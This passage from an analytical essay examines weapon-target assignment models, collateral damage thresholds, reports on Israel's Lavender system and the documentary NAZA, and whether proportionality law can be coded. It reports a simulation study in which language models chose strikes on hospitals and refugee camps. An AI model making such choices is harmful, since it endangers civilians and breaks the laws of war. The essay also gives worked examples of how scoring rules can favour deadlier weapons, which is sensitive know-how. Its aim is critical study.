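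More recent models mostly leave out civilian harm. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a fast solver on an assignment problem whose two goals are to leave few targets standing and to use few weapons. The models of Norkin, of Mammadov and colleagues, and of Autenrieb and Ostermann, described earlier, have no harm term either. Four papers are too few to estimate how common harm terms are in the field.

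Including civilian harm is fairly easy mathematically. The solver that Huang and colleagues tested can in principle take any number of goals and constraints. In the pattern-based method described earlier, each pattern, meaning a complete set of weapons for one target, could have a fixed harm figure alongside its surviving value. A price on harm would then change only the pattern's score, and a limit per strike would remove the patterns that exceed it. A limit on total harm is a little harder because it links all the targets. Two strikes near the same apartment block would also complicate the calculation, because adding their harm figures could count the same deaths twice.

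A likelier reason is that the literature focuses on missile defence, where the omission matters less. In attack planning, a researcher may also assume that other staff will estimate the harm later. Whether their estimate makes up for the missing term depends on how they use it. If they only approve or reject the weapon the program recommends, their check works as a limit. With a threshold of 5, they would approve L without anyone having considered S.

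### What collateral damage estimates count

US forces must prepare a collateral damage estimate before any pre-planned airstrike. Dillenburger describes the five-level procedure under a 2009 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which aimed to make it "simple and repeatable". At each level, analysts draw a hazard area around the aimpoint, based on the weapon and how it will be used. If the area contains no collateral objects, they stop and rate the risk as low. If it contains some, they move to the next level for a closer look. They may also consider other weapons, aimpoints or methods of attack. If objects remain inside the area at the fifth level, the target is rated "5-High", and the commander decides whether its military value justifies the risk.

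Rating civilian harm by a shared method has advantages over leaving it to each planner's judgement. Two analysts with the same facts should reach the same rating, and most of the effort goes to the dangerous cases. But the ratings are coarse, so two weapons that both rate low look equally acceptable even if one leaves a wider margin around a school.

The procedure also covers only some of the strikes that kill civilians. Dillenburger cites figures for Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, when 35 US and allied bombings killed 437 civilians. Only two were pre-planned. Most of the others supported ground troops already in contact with the enemy, when there was little time or information. A better estimate for planned strikes could therefore have prevented only a small share of those deaths. The figures can't be used to judge how well the estimates worked, because they omit the number of bombings of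 each kind that killed nobody.

Even an accurate estimate leaves out harm that occurs later or elsewhere. Suppose a bomb destroys an electrical substation when nobody is nearby. The estimate is zero, but if the substation powered a hospital and a water pumping station, patients may die over the following days and many more people may fall ill from dirty water. The 2009 instruction places special restrictions on targets whose destruction could cause grave environmental or biological harm, which may cover a chemical plant but probably not an ordinary substation.

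A casualty threshold turns the estimate into a rule that either bars a strike or sends it to someone more senior for approval. A program can treat a bar as a limit and discard the option, but a strike that needs approval can still go ahead. A program that discarded such strikes would remove some that a general might have approved, while one that ignored the rule would recommend strikes that the local commander has no authority to order.

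Thresholds usually apply to the expected harm of a single strike. A strike that is certain to kill four people and one with a 10 percent chance of killing 40 both have an expected harm of 4 deaths, so both pass a threshold of 5. So do 100 strikes with an expected harm of 4 each, although their combined expected harm is 400 deaths. A limit on the total would change the choice of weapons. With a limit of 100 deaths across the 100 targets in the earlier example, the program could use L on at most 14 of them and would have to use S on the rest.

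### Lavender and the thresholds reported in Gaza

Casualty thresholds have been central to a dispute about Israel's war in Gaza since 2024. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. The officers described Lavender as a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

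Two of the officers said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked. It had previously authorized none when attacking low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it authorized more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander.

The officers also said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets. These bombs can bring down a whole building on the people inside. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one officer said, adding that guided bombs were in short supply. By the officers' account, the army weighed the cost of a bomb against the importance of the target, and it set a limit on civilian deaths.

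An invented example shows how that combination works. A junior target is worth 2 points. A guided bomb has a kill probability of 0.9, costs 1 point and would kill three civilians on average. An unguided bomb has a kill probability of 0.8, costs 0.1 points and would kill 12. Both are within a limit of 15 civilian deaths. The guided bomb scores 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the unguided one 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5, so the rule selects the unguided bomb, which would kill four times as many civilians. A price of only 0.08 points per death would reverse the choice. For a senior target worth 50 points, the guided bomb wins by 44 to 39.9 even with no price on deaths, so civilians near the junior target are in more danger because he is worth less.

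Wrong labels make the threshold less protective than it looks. According to the officers, a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its sweeping use. If ten of every 100 men marked are not militants, 100 successful strikes kill ten civilians whom no threshold counts, because they are treated as targets. Any relatives who die with them count as harm accepted for a military gain that doesn't exist. +972 Magazine also reports that software miscounted the civilians in each household, so the army was comparing a poor estimate with the threshold.

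The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It told +972 Magazine that it had no such kill list and did not use AI to incriminate people. It called the systems "auxiliary tools" and said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. According to The Conversation, it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database". It also said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to a statement quoted in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In November 2023, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

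Whether Lavender is an AI system or a database matters little for the choice of weapons, since a threshold attached to either would have the same effect. The dispute about independent checks matters more, because those checks would catch some of the wrong labels. If the officers are right, most of the harm they describe came from deliberate policy, made worse by bad data. The army chose the thresholds and preferred the cheaper bombs, while Lavender rated people and did not match them with weapons. Lavender is therefore a poor example of a pairing program with a misspecified objective, though a program that applied the same rules would produce the same strikes.

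More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, including some who had calculated how many civilians were likely to die in each house (Abraham and Szor 2026, *‘NAZA’*). They conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional rather than a by-product of the war. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* quotes Abraham on the scale of the forecasts: "Sometimes it can be 500 NAZA". The film supports the earlier account but is not fully independent of it, because Abraham reported both and some of the film's testimony had already appeared in his articles.

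Israel maintains that it tries hard to spare civilians and accuses Hamas of using them as human shields, an accusation Hamas rejects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that Israel condemned the documentary *NAZA* when almost no one had seen it. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimize casualties, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) objects that collateral damage estimates were inputs to decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

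Grobman is right that a forecast of 12 deaths isn't an order to strike, and an officer who produced forecasts may not have known why a commander approved one strike and refused another. But a threshold links the forecast to the decision. If the rule allows 15 deaths and the forecast is 12, the strike can go ahead unless someone objects, so an outsider would most need to know how often commanders objected. Zlochin's claim about the system's purpose may also be true of a threshold when an army first adopts it, because any limit is stricter than none. But the officers reported that the limit for junior targets was loosened, from zero deaths to 15 or 20.

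In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI turned mass bombardment into thousands of separate decisions, each of which the army could defend on its own terms, while nobody examined the total. The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, including fighters. A month earlier, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000, but the deputy chief of staff described all of the dead as "terrorists". If the army's records classified the dead in the same way, they would show no civilian harm even if the total were exact, and a price or limit based on those records would have no effect.

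## Whether proportionality and precautions can be written into the program

The law of armed conflict restricts how much civilian harm an attacker may cause for a given military gain, so whoever adds that harm to the formula, as a penalty or a limit, cannot choose the figure freely. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some are worded almost like instructions for an optimization program, but proportionality, the best known, is much harder to turn into code.

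### What the treaty requires

Article 51(5)(b) sets the proportionality rule, which bars attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to (i) do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, (ii) choose weapons and methods with all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm, and (iii) refrain from launching any attack that would break the proportionality rule. When attacks on different military objectives would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to select the one that endangers civilians least.

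Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage that a commander expects, not on the results. An attack can therefore be unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody, or lawful even if it kills many people, provided nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

A paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) describes precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. A weapon that suited a target on the first day of a 72-hour planning cycle may be the wrong one on the third if the street outside has filled with people. Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only officers above a particular level of command. The paper rejects that reading and ties the duty to whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution.

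The protocol bound 169 states by April 2010, according to *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an edition of the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A few more have joined since. The United States signed in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding. The ICRC notes that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in customary law as well as in the protocol. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that also works on the law of war, finds the duty of precautions in Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

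The United States accepts that proportionality and feasible precautions bind its forces. Article 57(3) is one of the easier rules to program, but the United States has said that it is not customary law and that attackers may apply it subject to accomplishing the mission and to acceptable risk.

### Which rules resemble optimization

| Rule | Closest form in a program | What someone must still decide |
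|---|---|---|
| Verify the target, 57(2)(a)(i) | A constraint that excludes unverified targets | How much checking is feasible |
| Choose means that minimize harm, 57(2)(a)(ii) | Minimize expected civilian harm among workable weapons | How much effectiveness or risk to trade for less harm |
| Prefer the less dangerous of similar objectives, 57(3) | Minimize danger among targets of similar value | How close two advantages must be to count as similar |
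| Refrain if the harm would be excessive, 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | A limit on harm that rises with the advantage | How fast the limit rises |

A program could exclude any target whose record nobody has checked for a month, and that rule might have caught an outdated label like the one in Minab. But no fixed number of days is equivalent to "everything feasible", because a staff that can watch a building for a week can check far more than one whose own troops are under fire from it.

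The duty to minimize harm is simple when two weapons are equally effective and available. The planner uses the one that would harm fewer civilians, and a program can do the same without assigning a value to a life. But two weapons are rarely equal in both respects. The small weapon S in the previous section reduced expected deaths from 4 to 0.5 but was less likely to destroy the target. Whether using it is a feasible precaution depends on how much a miss would matter. The United Kingdom and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. On that reading, even the duty to minimize harm requires some weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

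Article 57(3) applies to the pipeline from an earlier example, which stops working if either of its two pumping stations fails. Attacking either station brings the same advantage, so if one is beside a village and the other is in open country, the attacker should choose the one in open country. A program that assigns each station its own target value can apply this rule only if someone has recorded that the stations are substitutes.

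The word "similar" creates a less obvious difficulty. Suppose a staff needs to attack one of three targets and treats two advantages as similar when they differ by no more than one point.

| Target | Military advantage | Civilians endangered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 9.2 | 20 |
| C | 8.4 | 10 |

B is similar to A and less dangerous, so the staff should prefer B to A. By the same reasoning, it should prefer C to B. But A and C differ by 1.6 points, so the rule does not apply to them, and a commander who goes by military advantage will prefer A to C. These preferences are circular, so a program cannot rank the targets until someone adds another instruction. For example, the staff could compare every target only with the most valuable one, which would select B.

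Proportionality limits the civilian harm a strike may cause, and the limit rises with the military advantage expected from the strike. A fixed casualty threshold cannot express this rule. A threshold of five would allow a strike that would kill four civilians even if the target were almost worthless, and bar a strike that would kill six even if it would stop the guns shelling a city. A force may have good reasons to adopt a threshold as policy, but meeting it does not make a strike lawful.

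A strike can also be proportionate and still break the duty of precautions, if a less harmful weapon would have worked as well. A program that discards excessive strikes and then maximizes damage does not favor that weapon. If the staff relies on the program to choose the weapon, its objective is misspecified, and agreement on what "excessive" means would not fix it.

### The argument against a formula

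The case against encoding proportionality can be set out in five steps.

1. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage.
2. To make the comparison, a program needs a number for each and a rate of exchange between them.
3. Nobody has agreed on a rate.
4. The advantage of destroying a target changes with circumstances.
5. Therefore no fixed formula states the rule.

Almost everyone accepts that the proportionality rule involves a comparison, but many decisions do not require a precise one. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. It accepted that close cases would leave room for argument, but expected reasonable commanders to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Demolishing a full apartment block to kill one sentry is clearly excessive, so the difficulty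 lies in closer cases.

A program may not need to be given numbers and a rate for trading harm against advantage. Software can show a commander the Pareto front without combining the two, and a language model can work from a description in words. But any method that then accepts some strikes and rejects others implies a rate, or a range of rates, even if nobody wrote one down.

Human commanders also weigh civilian deaths against military value. Suppose a commander approves a strike worth 10 points that would kill four civilians on average, and refuses one worth 6 points that would also kill four on average. If the commander applies a steady rate, the approval implies that a death counts for less than 2.5 points, and the refusal implies more than 1.5. Supporters of encoding can argue that a formula would only make this rate explicit, so that a lawyer could object to it.

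Despite this advantage, a rate inferred from past decisions may not be lawful. Suppose the same commander later approves a strike worth 12 points that would kill ten. This implies a rate below 1.2 points per death, which contradicts the earlier refusal. The commander may have been inconsistent, or may have refused the earlier strike for a reason not reflected in the two numbers, such as the chance to attack at night when the building would be empty. A program fitted to these decisions would not distinguish between such reasons, and it would reproduce any unlawful approvals in the data.

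There is no agreed rate, and the same committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. But people who disagree about the rate may still agree on a range. Suppose every reasonable commander would put it between 0.5 and 5 points per death. The harm from a strike with an expected gain of 9 points would then be acceptable at every rate in the range if it were below 1.8 deaths, and excessive at every rate if it were above 18. Software could warn against strikes above 18 deaths and refer those in between to a person to decide.

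This seems the best answer to the argument, though its benefits are modest. The middle band is wide and probably contains most of the decisions that trouble lawyers. Inflated target values would also raise both boundaries. A strike below 1.8 deaths may still violate the duty to take precautions. Such software would be safer if it issued only warnings, because staff could easily mistake a "pass" for legal approval.

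A planner can deal with some changes in circumstances by updating the program's inputs. After the enemy has crossed a bridge, for example, the planner can lower the bridge's value and run the program again, perhaps faster than a staff could revise its plan by hand. Assigning a value is harder when the advantage of a strike depends on the rest of the plan. Several states declared, when they joined the protocol, that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its separate parts. Suppose each strike on the two bridges from the earlier example would kill two civilians on average. Four deaths may be acceptable for closing the river, which takes both strikes. But if the commander does not intend to attack the second bridge, the strike on the first would kill two people for almost no gain. Whether the first strike is proportionate therefore depends on the commander's intentions,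 which a target value for that bridge cannot represent.

A more detailed model could include the link between the bridges, but its designers would also have to include the ceasefire talks due tomorrow, the flood that will close the road anyway, and whatever else turns out to matter. Human commanders also overlook such things, but they can consider a factor that nobody listed in advance.

The conclusion therefore holds, but it rules out only a fixed formula that replaces the legal judgement, not software that estimates harm, suggests less harmful weapons or flags doubtful cases. Such software is comparable to a speed limiter in a car. A driver limited to 50 kilometres an hour may still break the law by doing 45 past children playing in the road, but the limiter prevents some accidents, as long as drivers do not rely on it instead of watching the road.

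### Whether decision support helps or crowds out judgement

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning it requires. Commanders could then make decisions that seem justified by an algorithm but break the law. Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in an older trend towards putting such judgements into numbers, which also produced casualty thresholds, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices. She thinks people underestimate this effect because they regard the systems as mere tools whose errors a human will correct.

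Even an accurate casualty estimate can draw an officer's attention away from precautions. An officer who sees an estimate of 12 deaths beside a limit of 15 will naturally ask whether 12 is low enough. The duty of precautions requires the officer to ask first whether another weapon or another hour of the day would reduce the 12 deaths to 2.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar view in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It holds that humans must make legal determinations, including whether expected harm would be excessive. They may use software to estimate weapon effects or collateral damage, but relying on a single output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand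 and challenge the software's output, and to have enough time to deliberate.

One of the ICRC's concerns is that a single output can merge several decisions that different people used to make. In its example, a machine-learning system might report 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommend striking it with long-range artillery as the best course of action. This output covers what the vehicle is, whether it is dangerous and which weapon to use. It doesn't include who is nearby, and an officer who can only accept or reject it has no obvious point at which to ask.

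The ICRC contrasts such systems with older rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input and is easier to explain, but handles poorly any factors that nobody can encode. Solvers for Manne's formula are mostly closer to rule-based software. An analyst can trace exactly why the formula ranks one plan above another, but this is little help to a commander who sees only the ranking.

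In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring human judgement, and that machines may one day carry out that analysis as well as people or better. He notes that states disagree about whether the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He also quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred approach as a product of the law's history rather than a necessary part of it.

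Jensen and the Red Cross disagree about whether the law requires a person to do the reasoning or only requires that it be done properly. The treaty refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s presumably had people in mind, but that does not settle what help those people may use. The disagreement matters most for weapons that select their own targets, which are Jensen's subject. With a decision-support system, a person still formally decides, so both sides can accept the software as an aid.

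Jensen's position also offers little support for a fixed formula. If Article 57 prescribes an analysis, a program that only compares an estimate with a threshold does not carry it out. A program that attempted the full analysis would be hard to test, because close cases have no agreed answers. Researchers could give the same invented cases to the program and to experienced commanders and lawyers, then check whether the program's answers fell within the range of theirs. Passing would show only that the program can imitate accepted judgements, but armed forces require little more of a newly promoted commander.

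Others argue, more practically, that these tools can improve compliance now, provided that a human decides. Dorsey acknowledges that the tools can help prevent violations in some cases, and cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses on using AI to reduce civilian harm. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, makes a detailed case. HENSOLDT makes military sensors and Fraunhofer IOSB is a German research institute, so both have a stake in the answer.

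In one scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, a submarine's image classifier cannot classify an approaching boat as civilian or military. The software warns the officer and highlights the part of the image that looks military. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB write that asking the user "guarantees the proportionality here." But the officer never weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The software helps to identify the boat, which is the task in Article 57(2)(a)(i). Such tools may help civilians most by improving identification, although this scenario is an illustration rather than a trial.

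### Attempts to compute proportionality

The best-known early attempt was the "ethical governor" for armed robots, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed in the late 2000s. It was a module between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposed actions. It allowed a lethal action only if the action violated no encoded prohibition and at least one encoded obligation required it. If an action passed, the governor searched the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to its surroundings. The amount of harm it allowed depended on the military necessity assigned to the target.

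Arkin's design handled the search for a less harmful weapon more directly than most of the assignment models described earlier. People had to supply both the necessity of each target and the harm each level of necessity could justify, so the design did not itself calculate what counts as excessive. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the design only in simulation.

A more recent model produces a proportionality score that changes over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a human planner and an AI system assessing a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. Their model tracks six quantities, including the planner's trust in the AI and the authority delegated to it. Authority rises with trust and with shared awareness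 of the situation, and falls with uncertainty. At the start, trust adds 0.18, shared awareness adds 0.0875 and uncertainty subtracts 0.0875, so authority begins to grow.

The score stays slightly positive for the first half hour. Then trust collapses, the planner's side withdraws authority from the AI, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44 percent of the planning window, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team must delay, replan or abandon the attack.

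The score falls largely because the model makes the military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority. This does not fit the legal rule, though it may be a reasonable way to represent how well the team works. Disabling the air defences would be worth the same to the pilots whether or not a planner trusted the software. If two staffs planned the same attack with the same information, the model would assign a greater advantage to the one that delegated more to the AI. The share of time with a positive score is not a legal test either, since proportionality depends on what the commander expects when deciding. Maathuis and Cools give no formula for the score itself, so a reader cannot tell how much advantage offsets a given amount of harm.

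Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, focus on that rate. They want to test military AI in far more simulated situations than people could review, with people applying their judgement before and after the simulation. They assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist, and ask how much weight each should have. Their example uses invented data for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios, scored on proportionality and on force protection, which stands in for military advantage. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10.

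Their three methods derive the weights from how much the scores vary. The scenario with the higher total is the one in which they would rather use the weapon.

| Method | Weight on proportionality | Total for Scenario 1 | Total for Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the variation is spread across scenarios | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far the variation departs from an expert's forecast | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
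| How the spread for one score compares with the other | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on proportionality passes about 0.54, so the result depends on the choice of weighting method. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement, which only the method using the expert's forecast does. But that method weights a criterion by how far the variation in its scores differs from the forecast, rather than by its importance. If the expert had forecast the variation in the proportionality score exactly, proportionality would have had zero weight.

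The other two methods also have problems. The method based on even spread gives the most weight to a score whose variation is similar in every scenario, but Akay and colleagues argue that such a score should count for less. When there are only two scores, the method that compares the spreads gives each a weight of 0.50, whatever the data.

Their principle that casualties should receive less weight if they remain high in every scenario raises a deeper difficulty. It makes sense for ranking options, because if three plans would each kill about 20 civilians, the number of deaths does not help to choose between them. But the law also requires the planner to ask whether any of the three is acceptable. A ranking cannot show this, and the principle would give civilian deaths the least weight when every option would kill many civilians.

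The problem takes another form with language models, because their trade-offs appear only in their choices. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 30 simulations with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In each simulation, a single model ran six invented countries in a crisis. On each of 14 turns, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations.

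| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

The difference between Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 is statistically reliable, but the difference between Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o is not. The six countries together had up to 252 actions per simulation, so even LLaMA 3.1 used only about 1.4 percent of the possible actions on civilian targets. That is still alarming, because deliberate attacks on hospitals and refugee camps are normally unlawful. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half of the actions they could choose from were strikes, and that the study has no human players for comparison.

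These results mainly concern distinction, the rule against attacking civilians and civilian objects. To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, the average from three past incidents. A bridge counts as 5, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential city as 221. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on.

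The average number of deaths per strike can also fall while the total rises. A model that strikes one refugee camp and no other civilian or dual-use target averages 86 expected deaths per strike. If it also strikes nine bridges, the average drops to 13.1 but total expected deaths rise to 131, so training a model to lower this average could teach it to bomb more bridges.

The benchmark scores harm but not military advantage, so it cannot show whether a model respects proportionality. It also cannot test the choice of weapon, because the available strikes differ only in their targets. To test proportionality, researchers could present a model with the same bridge and the same expected deaths twice, once while an enemy column is crossing and once after the road beyond it has been abandoned, and see whether the decision changes. To test precautions, they could add a smaller weapon that would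 work equally well and see whether the model picks it.

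## When stronger optimization widens the gap between score and purpose

A model could lower its average deaths per strike by bombing more bridges, but only if something made it search for such a strategy. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for high scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) represents it as a threshold. The process accepts only options that score at least c, and a higher c means more pressure. By that measure, one process exerts more pressure than another if it reaches higher scores on the same objective. The higher scores are welcome if the objective matches the purpose, but otherwise some of the gain may come from the mismatch.

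### Where the pressure comes from

A better solver finds a higher-scoring plan among the same options. In the earlier example of the radar and the bunker, swapping the missile and the rocket cut the expected surviving value from 10 to 4. Once a solver has found the highest-scoring plan among those options, more optimization can't improve the score.

More candidate pairings raise the best score a solver can reach. A staff might compare five ways of attacking a target, while software could compare 300 by combining ten weapons, five aimpoints and six times of day.

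Training searches for a decision rule instead of a single plan. The program runs through simulated engagements, sometimes millions, and shifts its rule towards whatever earned more reward. It can arrive at behaviour nobody listed as an option.

An organization that rewards high scores adds pressure from outside the program, as American headquarters did with the body count. Its officers cannot change how the program calculates the score, but they can change the inputs, for example by listing a launcher, its truck and its shed as three targets. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that managers often forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal. This pressure can build for years, whereas the program's own search can go no further than the highest-scoring plan.

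### The optimizer's curse

Comparing more options can make a program overestimate the one it picks, even if its objective is right and nobody is gaming the estimates. Suppose every option for attacking a target has a true kill probability of 0.7, and the estimates are right on average but err with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate will usually be above 0.7.

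| Options compared | Average estimate for the chosen option | True kill probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With independent, normally distributed errors, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two options and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for a hundred.

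A planner who needs a 90 percent chance of destroying the target would see the 0.95 in the last row and fire one weapon, but the real chance is 70 percent. With a single unselected estimate of 0.7, the same planner would have fired two weapons and reached 91 percent.

The table shows the worst case, in which the options are equally good and their estimates differ only because of error. If three options truly have kill probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the program picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the kill probability of its choice by about 0.05. The original paper gave an overestimate of about 0.02, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to an error in the simulation. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought as the options become more different.

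Stronger optimization also widens the gap less when the estimates share errors. If they all come from one damage model that is too optimistic, they are all too high. The planner's chosen estimate is still wrong, but comparing more options and picking the highest adds little further error.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate, not in a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option that looks best is still the best guess. But some weapons have been tested more thoroughly than others, and in that case a longer list of options can make the decision itself worse. Suppose one well-tested weapon has a known kill probability of 0.75, while each rival has a true probability of 0.7 but only an uncertain estimate of the kind described above. The program wrongly picks the rival 31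 percent of the time when there is one, and picks one of the rivals more than 99 percent of the time when there are twenty.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. That would bring the twenty rivals back to about 0.7, and the program would choose the well-tested weapon. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior expectations, which may be hard for a weapon that has seldom been fired.

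### Harm estimates that have to pass a limit

The same selection effect can weaken a limit on civilian harm. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) studies medical treatments and maintenance schedules that must stay within a budget. It points out that the plans that pass a test of estimated cost are disproportionately those with underestimated costs. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the general case, in which a decision-maker accepts an option because its estimate clears a threshold.

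Suppose the limit is 5 expected civilian deaths, and every available way of attacking a target would kill 6 civilians on average. The harm estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 deaths. If the staff estimates the harm of one option, the estimate falls below the limit about 31 percent of the time. If a program evaluates ten options with independent errors, at least one passes 97.5 percent of the time. The options that pass have an average estimate of 3.7 deaths but would kill 6 civilians on average.

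In this example, the program kept proposing options until one passed, though nobody ignored the limit or altered an estimate. With enough attempts, an option will probably pass by luck.

The staff can't solve this by considering fewer options, because the duty of precautions requires it to look for less harmful ones. A longer list may contain a weapon that really would kill only 0.5 people on average. But a program that picks the highest kill probability among weapons with estimated harm under the limit does not favor that weapon over a larger one whose harm the staff has underestimated.

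The result also depends on the errors differing between options. If all ten estimates use the same wrong count of the people in a building, they will mostly pass or fail together, so trying more options changes little. Errors in modelling how each weapon's blast spreads are more likely to differ.

### Goodhart's law in weapon-target pairing

The optimizer's curse is one way a measure can fail once someone selects on it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants and call this one regressional. A high score usually reflects both real merit and lucky error, so the real merit tends to be lower than the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as the easiest to counter, because statistical corrections like Smith and Winkler's exist.

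In the extremal variant, the search moves into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a harm model adds one expected death for each step up in weapon size, and analysts have found it accurate for three small sizes. To raise the kill probability, a program proposes size 8. The model forecasts eight deaths, but a weapon that large brings down the apartment block next door and kills 60. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

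Causal failures occur when an action changes the measure without advancing the goal. Suppose a staff notices that radio traffic drops when an enemy headquarters stops working, and so scores attacks by how much traffic they would remove. A light weapon that knocks down the antenna then scores as well as a heavy one that destroys the bunker underneath. If the light weapon is cheaper, the program chooses it, and the radio traffic stops while the headquarters continues to send orders by motorcycle.

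The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. Suppose a program attacks only objects that its image-recognition model identifies as launchers with at least 90 percent confidence. The enemy hides its real launchers under nets, which lowers the model's confidence to 60 percent, and parks decoys in the open, where the model identifies them as launchers with 95 percent confidence. The program then attacks only decoys. A 50 percent threshold would have included some real launchers too, so requiring a higher score made the result worse.

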